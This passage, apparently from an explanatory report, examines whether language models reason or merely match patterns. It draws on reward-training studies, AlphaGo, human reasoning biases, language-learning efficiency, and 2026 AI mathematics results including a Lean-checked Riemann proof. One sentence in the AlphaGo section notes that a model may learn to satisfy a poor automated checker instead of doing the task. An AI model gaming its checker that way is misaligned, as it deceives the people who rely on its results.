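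The new procedures also depended on pretraining. When the researchers pretrained a model on the same rules and equally many shortening steps, but with fewer steps in a row, it did not develop shortcuts nearly as well.

Adding a few outside examples can help when reward training alone brings no improvement. Cai and colleagues trained five models with up to 8 billion weights. Ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then repeatedly found problems at the edge of each model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed reward training. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed 256 times, the new models solved 226, although they failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Because the teacher's solutions contributed to this gain, it is not evidence that reward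 alone adds abilities.

### What AlphaGo had that language models lack

In Go, reward and search had already taken a program beyond human examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (机器之心, 2026), a report in Chinese, covers an essay by Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, about the program's most famous move, move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games to predict a strong player's moves, gave this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A separate search then played out thousands of possible continuations and found that the move led to a better position.

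AlphaZero, its successor, used no human games. It was given the rules, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Training made its network more likely to suggest the moves that its search selected, and the improved network made the next search better. It became stronger than any human player, so in Go, at least, a system can learn more than it could by imitating people.

In some subjects, a program can easily check a language model's work by comparing a numerical answer with the right one, running code against tests or checking a formal proof. But the rules for written solutions are usually less exact than those of Go, where a program can compute the position that follows each move and, as Wen and colleagues note, every legal move is valid. A written solution can contain an invalid step and still end with the right answer. Outside mathematics and programming, there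 is often no reliable checker, and a model may learn to satisfy a poor one instead of doing the task.

Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent that was always about as good as it was, so it kept both winning and losing, and the results stayed informative. A fixed list of problems doesn't adjust to the model in this way. If a model always or never solves a problem, all its attempts score the same and it learns nothing from them. Choosing problems at the edge of a model's ability, as Zhang and Cai did, partly makes up for the lack of a matched opponent.

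Graepel argues that language models still lack the most important part, a separate search that can overrule intuition, because a chain of thought is only more next-token prediction. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that Graepel's criticisms, such as that models invent explanations afterwards, also apply to people. Reward training does use something outside the model to score its answers, but mainly during training, so afterwards the model has to rely on what that scoring built into its weights.

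### When the base chance is almost zero

A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so it also gives some probability to every finite answer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point this out, but add that many correct answers are "effectively invisible" in any realistic number of attempts. A probability above zero is therefore too weak a test of whether a model already has an ability. By that test, a network with random weights would have every ability, including whatever produced the mathematical discoveries of 2026, and reward could never add one. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem, and rely instead on what base models did in 128 or 1,024 attempts.

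Suppose a solution needs 20 unusual steps, and the base model takes each one with probability 1/10. It will take all 20 with probability 10⁻²⁰, so at a million attempts per second the first success would take about three million years on average. Training on the full problem would be useless, because no attempt would earn a reward. But if there are shorter problems that need only two of the steps, one attempt in 100 will succeed, and reward can make those steps reliable. Problems that add two more steps then become learnable in the same way. Each stage only selects from steps the model already takes fairly often, yet after ten stages the model can solve a problem that the base model would in practice never have solved.

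"Selecting" describes reward training well when the base model already succeeds once in 100 attempts, and most of the gains that Yue and colleagues studied seem to be of this kind. When the chance of success is 10⁻²⁰ per attempt, the distinction between selecting and adding has no practical meaning. Between these extremes, the right word depends on how many attempts one is willing to count. AlphaGo's move shows that even at a chance of 1 in 10,000, most of the work can lie in recognizing a good move. The network trained on human games would have produced the move eventually, but it could not have identified it as good.

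Pretraining still matters because reward training needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The experiments support this limit on where reward training can start, but they do not show that the trained model can solve only problems within the original text predictor's reach. That second limit may still apply to problems that have no easier versions and no reliable way to check an answer.

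## Comparisons with human reasoning

Critics usually judge language models against an exact procedure that works for any input, such as carrying digits in addition. People often fall short of that standard too. Some researchers argue that if people also reason by matching patterns, then describing models as "only pattern matching" does not distinguish them from people.

This argument has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that a model's mistake cannot show that it isn't reasoning if people make the same kind of mistake, since nobody concludes from such mistakes that people can't reason. Comparing the mistakes that models and people make is enough to test this. The ambitious version is that models and people reach their answers by the same kind of process. Testing that requires evidence about what happens inside both.

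### Rules that people know and still break

In 1968 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards that read D, F, 3 and 7. The rule was that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and people had to say which cards they would turn over to check it. The right choices are D and 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks the rule. Most people chose D, but they were much more likely to add the 3 than the 7.

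Many more people succeed when the cards stand for customers in a bar. The cards then read beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The logic is the same, but most people know how to catch someone breaking this rule. Mathematics students and academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time, according to the review of this research in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022).

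Belief also affects how people judge arguments. Most people see that "some students are professors" does not follow from "all students read" and "some people who read are professors". The argument has the same flaw if "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", but people accept it far more often. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable.

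The psychologist Gary Lupyan found similar errors with even simpler rules. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), he reports that some educated adults call 798 an odd number, even though they can state the rule for even numbers and have unlimited time. A sizeable minority think 400 is "more even" than 798. *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013) describes another of Lupyan's experiments, about a contest open only to grandmothers in which every entrant has the same chance of winning. People tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one.

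Lupyan concludes that human procedures only approximate rules and never fully abstract from the particular case. The errors don't show that this is always true, because people who correctly call 798 even may be applying the rule exactly.

### The same effects in models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new questions of these kinds to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. They gave the questions to nearly 1,000 people and five models, including GPT-3.5. Both people and models were more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. On the card task, most people did no better than chance, and even the 15 per cent who took longest to answer beat chance only when the rules were realistic. The models generally did better than people, and they also did better when the rules were realistic.

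People and models made different mistakes on the card task, though. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3 in Wason's version. The models did this less often and were more likely to pick a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. The exact mix of the models' errors depended partly on how the researchers scored them.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the shared bias. Models may have copied it from text in which people reason badly. Alternatively, people and models may both have learned it because most conclusions they encounter are believable, so favouring believable ones usually helps. If the models copied the bias, the resemblance reflects only what was in the text and is not evidence that they reason the way people do. The experiment does not distinguish between these origins.

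Later studies, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises, found such effects in other kinds of inference too. But they are not a fixed feature of language models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models on 160 arguments. These are some of the scores:

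| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The gaps are a rough measure of bias because half the arguments used nonsense words, which the researchers counted as unbelievable. The scores at the bottom of the table allow for little bias by any measure. Size alone does not explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Poddar and colleagues ask whether the best models are becoming formal logic engines rather than reasoning more like humans.

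### Everyday cause and effect

People might reason more systematically about familiar events than about logic puzzles. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, with 142 people and 46 models. Each question described a small scene and offered two ways to fill a gap. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table, it should get colder, but both often still choose "warmer".

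People were right 71 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. Irrelevant details changed their answers. If a painting or Chicago is north of Ali, it is still north after Ali turns around, but people scored 58 per cent on questions about nearby objects and 64 per cent on those about distant places. The models also did better on distant places. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched people's, was right only 61 per cent of the time. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy.

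Carelessness does not explain the human errors. When people in a second group were shown the questions they had got wrong a second time, they tended to repeat their mistakes and wrote justifications for them. But some of these people may have understood the question differently. When coffee was on the table, 79 per cent correctly said that it would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew. Because almost everyone gave the same "wrong" answer about the stew, they may have assumed that the story mentioned the stove because it was heating the stew, which would be a sensible kind of sensitivity to content.

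Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produced this resemblance. They examined attention heads as follows:

1. They changed the relation in each question, for instance from "north of" to "south of", which changes the right answer. Separately, they changed a detail that should make no difference, such as "painting" to "mountain".
2. They ran the original question again, but replaced one head's activity with its activity on a changed version, and measured how far the model's answer moved.
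3. They ranked heads by whether the irrelevant detail or the relation moved the answer more, and called the two extremes content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive.
4. They switched off the top heads of each kind and compared the model's answers with people's again.

Switching off content-sensitive attention heads quickly reduced how closely the models' answers matched people's, while switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match less than switching off heads at random. These results held when the researchers combined data from 15 models. The researchers conclude that the models give human-like answers *because* the models match patterns.

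Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because people's accuracy varied with details that should not matter, and only heads that respond to such details could reproduce that variation. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect all later layers, and switching them off did more harm to the models' accuracy. Above all, the researchers could intervene only in the models. Their experiment is good evidence about where the models' human-like errors come from, but the claim that people share the mechanism is still based on the similarity of the answers.

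### Better than people and less like them

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored highest in the same study, with 90 and 87 per cent. Both did better than people and resembled them less, because they avoided mistakes that people often make. DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought, which may explain some of its lead, since the researchers took the open models' answers straight from their output probabilities. Its chain of thought still helped to predict which questions people would get wrong.

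This complicates the argument from shared errors. "People do it too" is a fair defence of Gemma-4-12b, but it matters less for stronger models such as GPT-5.2, which no longer make some of the errors people make. Models also make mistakes that people mostly avoid, such as looking for the trick in a riddle that has been changed to remove it.

Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the best models still match patterns, and that post-training may have taught them to form abstractions better suited to the task. They acknowledge that they could not inspect these models to check. They may be right, but scores cannot be used to test their suggestion, because it fits models that make content-sensitive errors as well as it fits models that do not.

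### Making sense of nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas studied a task that models do surprisingly well. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random, pronounceable nonsense, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "but", and endings such as "-ed", and asked a model to translate the result into normal English.

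One passage came from an ESPN article about American football, which they tested on the day it appeared, so it could not have been in the training text. The writer doubted whether the Pittsburgh Steelers should trade for a player called Smith just after the best season of his career. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced these translations, among others:

| Original | Nonsense version | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
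| recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards | dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | had 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| one-year extension for $12 million | stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | one-year deal for $12 million |
| the Dolphins | the Phlal | the Eagles |
| underpaid on his old contract | phrisped on his scybe thwique | put on waivers |
| relative mediocrity | plulk scrowth | steady growth |

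Gemini evidently inferred from the numbers that the text was about football, and this helped it interpret the surrounding words. It recognised a story about a player's statistics and contract and supplied real team names, though the wrong ones. It also lost the writer's point, translating a warning not to forget seven mediocre years as a warning not to forget seasons of "steady growth". Gemini recovered the usual content of such articles but made mistakes in what was specific to this one.

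A single real word can change how a model interprets a whole passage. Another passage was a recent Reddit post asking whether a Dutch bacon could be eaten raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about the safety of the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about whether a Dutch smoked meat was safe to eat straight from the packet. Its main mistake was changing the meat from pork to beef.

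In another test, the researchers replaced every content word in a passage about American law with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the passage's subject, the priority of federal over state law. It also named Massachusetts, as the original did, although nothing left in the passage identifies that state. This suggests that the model drew on training text about Massachusetts. The researchers could not rule out that the training text included the passage itself, so the football article is better evidence.

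Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas infer that models are not parrots or databases, since a newly invented word has no stored meaning to look up. They compare the process to reading a blurred word that is illegible alone but clear in a sentence, and call it "a very human one". The football result rules out looking up a stored article but not recombining familiar phrases, because "receptions for … yards" is a stock formula in sports news. The comparison with people is also only an analogy. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give no human scores on the task, and they think people would do worse, either because models have learned more complex patterns from far more text or because models use the same patterns more effectively.

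### Following a rule on purpose

A critic can grant all this and reply that people can also follow a rule exactly when they choose to. Someone who has called 798 odd can look at the last digit, see the mistake and apply the rule to the next number. Lupyan largely agrees. He told Barncard that people can follow such rules, though not always perfectly, and can build computers that follow them perfectly. He considers it a big question where this ability comes from.

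Millière and Buckner argue that belief bias occurs when associations with particular content help or hinder the use of a rule that ignores content. This fits the evidence better than the view that people only match patterns, because a person who can recognise the error must have some way to represent the right answer. Expertise reduces the interference without removing it. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems*, mathematical experts did better than other people on simple subtraction problems, but a problem's framing still affected them.

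Models can also follow stated rules that conflict with the patterns of ordinary text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of invented languages to several models but gave no example sentences. The rules often required output that is unlikely in ordinary text, so relying on familiar word sequences would produce errors. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, although performance varied a lot. This counts against the claim that models use only surface regularities, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't count against pattern matching in a broader sense.

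People and models can both follow rules, but they might differ in how reliably they do it. Testing this fairly requires giving both the same chance to work through the problem. A person with pencil and paper is more like a model writing a chain of thought than like a model limited to a single forward pass.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use aids such as numerals and diagrams to explain how pattern-matching minds can do mathematics. A critic can answer that people invented these aids, while models learned them from human text. Humanity as a whole did invent them, but almost every individual also learns notation from others. A better test would be whether a model can invent a useful notation for a new problem. GPT-6 Astra did something like that when it made up a shorthand for unfamiliar games.

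### How much language a learner needs

People and models differ most clearly in how much language they need. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children receive 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while developers often train large models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, at least 10,000 times as many. This ratio exaggerates the difference for any one skill, because the training text also teaches models law, chemistry and many other subjects that young children don't learn.

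The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by limiting the training text and testing mainly grammar. One track allows 10 million words, about what a child receives in the first two to five years, and another allows 100 million, roughly the total by age 12, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025). In a typical test, a model must assign a higher probability to the correct one of two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature.

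*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the best entries and related work. Models trained on such amounts of text generally fell short of people, even with advantages that children lack. Most went through their text three to ten times, so a model given 100 million words could process a billion. Much of the text was also richer than what children hear. Only about a tenth of one winning model's training text was speech directed at children.

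Feng and colleagues used more realistic material, transcripts of recordings from 20 families with children aged 6 to 36 months. Small models trained on a single family's speech averaged 55 per cent on a grammar test, where guessing gives 50. Training on all the families together, about 2.8 million tokens, raised the score to 67 per cent. On a test of basic knowledge of the world, the score was 50 per cent either way. Even the combined transcripts contain far less speech than one child hears, so these results do not show what a model could learn from all of it. The transcripts also leave out what children see and touch, from which they probably learn much of what the second test covers.

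These results weaken the ambitious claim. If children and language models learned patterns in the same way, children should need far more language than they get. Feng and colleagues think the gap probably has several causes, including the models' design, how they learn and the kind of data they receive. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints that guide them to the right grammar. Large models learn a great deal of grammar without such constraints, but Millière and Buckner point out that they learn it from so much text that their success does not directly challenge his argument about children.

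A difference in how models and people learn does not prove that they reason differently once trained, since two people can reach the same method after very different amounts of practice. The difference matters more under Chollet's definition, which equates intelligence with the efficiency of learning new skills. It also gives some support to the view that pattern recognition limits what models can do, because a learner that needs many examples of each regularity is more likely to miss the rare ones, even if it makes the same mistakes as people on the common ones.

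## New mathematics and everyday work by the strongest systems

A model that solves an open problem in mathematics can't have memorized the solution, because nobody had solved the problem before. Parts of the solution can still come from the training text, because most new proofs rely partly on known methods, which mathematicians have described in many papers. The significance of each result depends on how much of it already existed and how hard the rest was to find.

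### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid of whole numbers, each point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 3² + 4² and 5² + 0² both equal 5². Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 6n pairs. Doing the same with a distance of 65 gives each point 36 partners, or about 18n pairs.

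Well-chosen longer distances give still more partners, but the total grows only as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts seem to have agreed.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, improved on the result by showing that δ can be 0.014.

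Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The partners at distance 5 come from numbers such as 3/5 + (4/5)i, whose size is 1. The model replaced this number system with an infinite sequence of more complicated ones, called number fields, of increasing degree. The degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one number in the field, so the system of numbers a + bi has degree 2. As the degree rises, certain primes split into more factors, and these combine to give exponentially many numbers of size 1 with the same denominator.

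Number fields usually become more unwieldy as their degree rises, which would cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using infinite class field towers, a construction known since the 1960s that keeps the unwieldiness bounded.

### Known ingredients and a new step

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or attached it to software that searches proof strategies. Staff gave it a collection of Erdős's problems as a test. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the proof in one shot and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. Two mathematicians on OpenAI's team checked the argument before outsiders did.

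Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the chain of thought in which the model wrote that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that the degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The proof depends on this idea. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the chain, so outsiders can't see how many false starts came before the idea.

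Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used small primes in a similar way, and other mathematicians had applied class field towers to error-correcting codes and to packing spheres. Alon and colleagues write that even the idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was "not altogether new". They count letting the degree grow without limit as a novel ingredient. Parts of the model's argument were harder than necessary. It used many primes at once, and Sawin saw on reading it that one was enough.

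This looks like a demanding kind of recombination. The pieces came from a distant branch of mathematics, and combining them was useful only if every estimate worked out. The number theorist Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, says in remarks quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

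The model had many problems to try, so we can't tell from this one success how often it would solve a randomly chosen open problem. This concern is weaker in the next case because mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as one of the hardest problems long before any model could attempt it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln x is prime. Adding up those chances predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He thought that all the points where this function equals zero, apart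 from some trivial exceptions, lie on a single line.

In August 2026 Anthropic set Claude to work on the problem. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 copies of itself, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a related result, which Anthropic presents as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas.

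An expert guided the successful attempt. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his note. Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November. He writes that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a toy setting and found the right setting to use them again. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he says.

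He gives one example. Decades ago, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a version of the hypothesis that uses polynomials instead of whole numbers. His method relies on multiplicity, as when a polynomial has the same root several times, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X links in the chain for primes up to X, a length that Alpöge thought would astonish his colleagues.

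Alpöge is describing his own work with his employer's product, and other experts have had trouble following the description. One told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

### Checking 17 million lines of code

Lean is a programming language for proofs. A Lean proof must spell out every definition and inference, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. He wrote in his note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later admitted this figure was a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

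The code builds on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people have written. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Alpöge and Claude therefore did not write the statement they had to prove, so they could not have accidentally made it easier by misstating the hypothesis.

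The day after the announcement, a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. The statement rests on four checks:

- Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
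- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly mathlib's statement. A library could otherwise redefine a term and prove something easier.
- Lean's kernel and several checkers by other programmers accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one, assuming ordinary set theory.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. People are coming to understand the proof more slowly. Rubinstein's guide for human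 readers has reached 265 pages, but its central inequality still rests on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove.

### What the results imply about ability

Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) compares it to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. He says that Claude could not have found the proof without Alpöge. He adds that the work depended on Lean and mathlib, and that fields such as medicine and business have nothing like them.

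The history at least partly supports Marcus's point about guidance. Claude failed in August with only encouragement and succeeded in November with an expert. The later attempt could also draw on new results from the autumn, so the expert's guidance may not fully explain the success. But Marcus's point doesn't apply to AI mathematics in general. According to Quanta Magazine, the Riemann proof differs from other recent results in seeming to need its guide's expertise. The unit distance proof had no guide, and OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a report cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

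Models can also find substantial mathematics without Lean, although formal checking made the Riemann proof credible. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance model worked without Lean, and people checked the proof by reading it. The Lean FRO notes that a Lean version, 1.2 million lines long, followed only in July.

"Brute force" is the weakest part of the comparison. Deep Blue was a chess machine that examined huge numbers of positions. Claude and the OpenAI model are general language models, and there are far too many possible proofs to try one by one. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Pagel (2026) likens what such systems do to the work of a research team, which proposes a strategy, splits it into smaller claims and abandons dead ends.

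Kambhampati's explanation, approximate retrieval followed by verification, is harder to dismiss. It fits the unit distance proof quite well, since the ingredients were known and people verified the outcome. It also fits the 650 failed ideas in August.

But a verifier can only reject bad combinations of theorems. The model still has to propose a good one before time runs out, and only a tiny fraction of combinations work. If approximate retrieval is selective enough to produce a proof that experts had missed for 80 years, the term may still describe the mechanism correctly, but it no longer implies much of a limit on what the model can do.

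Scott Aaronson (2026) jokingly titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then added a note explaining the irony because readers on social media thought he was belittling the models. The joke works against anyone who used the phrase "stochastic parrots" to predict that models would fail. It works less well against the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase, because that paper was about meaning, not test scores, and the proof checker Lean would accept a correct proof even from a writer who understood nothing.

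### What people understand

Marcus, Kambhampati and Aaronson are arguing about what models can do, whereas Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede are arguing about what a proof is for. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share it, because a proof lets a reader see why a theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because several programs verified 17 million lines of code is relying on testimony, although of a very reliable kind.

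This is a serious objection to calling the job finished. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. But it doesn't count against the claim that the system has a remarkable ability, because even someone who won't call the code a proof has to explain how Claude and Alpöge produced so many inferences, all of them valid, that lead to the right conclusion.

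The unit distance result comes much closer to De Toffoli and Duede's standard. Within days, mathematicians had shortened, generalised and improved it. Thomas Bloom, one of them, asked whether it had taught anyone something new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". AI proofs are therefore not inherently unintelligible, though very long ones may often be.

A readable explanation can also mislead. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow did not match the written proof. In such a case, the Lean check does not support the written proof.

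### Physics, research proposals and freelance projects

Strong results extend beyond pure mathematics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The model can't have looked up the solutions, because none had been published, though it may well have known the methods.

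Models have shown less skill at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that humans would agree 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score 60 per cent or more a few times in a hundred, so even this modest success is uncertain. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

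GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to the same family as the model that did the physics, but whatever improved between August and November did not show in these results. The labels are only expert opinion, so a model with better taste than the experts would also lose marks, but nothing suggests that this happened.

AI systems also did poorly at ordinary paid work when researchers compared their output with freelancers' in 2025. The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, used 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

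Much stronger models have replaced all the ones in that study, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do. It is still useful for comparison with other results from the same year. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, so how well a system did at mathematics was then a very poor guide to how well it would do a freelancer's job.

### Ease of checking as an explanation

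Pattern recognition alone doesn't obviously predict that models would be better at number theory than at judging which research is worthwhile, because number theorists' tricks are rarer in the training text than opinions about which research is worthwhile. Another explanation is that models become good at whatever people can easily check. During training, a reliable check gives reinforcement learning something to reward. After training, a person or program can let a model make many attempts and keep the one that passes.

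The two explanations can be compared by sorting tasks according to both:

| | Many similar examples in the training text | Few similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | School mathematics: strong | New proofs, games without instructions: strong |
| Hard to check | Fluent prose in a familiar style: strong | Choosing between new research proposals: weak |

Familiarity and ease of checking predict different results when a task has only one of them. Models don't struggle with new proofs or unfamiliar games, so familiarity can't be all that matters. They also write fluent prose without difficulty, though no program can mark it reliably, so ease of checking can't be all that matters either. They learned prose in pretraining, which doesn't need such marks. Either advantage seems to be enough, and models do badly when they have neither.

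Ease of checking also fits the division of labour in the Riemann proof fairly well. Alpöge chose the general direction, which nobody could test without pursuing it for weeks, and Claude did most of its best work once the direction was set. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain was a matter of judgement, and the unit distance model chose its own direction, against what most experts believed.

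Ease of checking is a weaker explanation for the results on riddles from which researchers had removed the trick. The answers are easy to check, yet models that had to respond at once often answered as if the trick were still there. The pattern-recognition account predicts that particular mistake, while ease of checking gives no reason to expect it. The models may never have been trained on altered riddles with a checker. But in that case their performance depends on the training they have had, and ease of checking is only a rough guide to where developers have provided it.

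Checking might also seem more important than it is, because success is easiest to see where checking is easy. If a model proposed a brilliant research programme, years might pass before anyone could tell. *TASTE* avoids this problem only by treating today's experts as right. Some tasks that are hard to check also differ from easily checked tasks in other ways. An animation project, for example, requires a model to handle large files and judge how moving pictures look, and difficulty with either could have caused the failures of 2025.

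Still, people who agree on little else accept some form of this explanation. Marcus and Kambhampati use it to argue that success in mathematics may not spread to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

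Their disagreement is therefore largely about how much valuable work people can test. The examples in circulation don't settle it, because each combines work that is easy to check with work that isn't. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. A negotiation has no agreed right answer, but a tax return follows written rules, and an accountant can check it line by line. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, imagines models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Much of a wedding plan is also easy to check, such as whether the hall is free and the total is within the budget, but it is harder to tell in advance whether the guests will enjoy themselves.

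## Forecasts of capability made from each view

If the limiting reading is right, models should stop improving where their training examples run out. People who hold the affirming reading expect models to keep improving for as long as developers can add data and computing power. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, for instance, argues that there is "no clear ceiling" on how smart such models could get. Other forecasters set aside the mechanism, measure what models can do over time and extrapolate the trend. Many forecasts of each kind can now be checked against results.

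### Predictions of a ceiling

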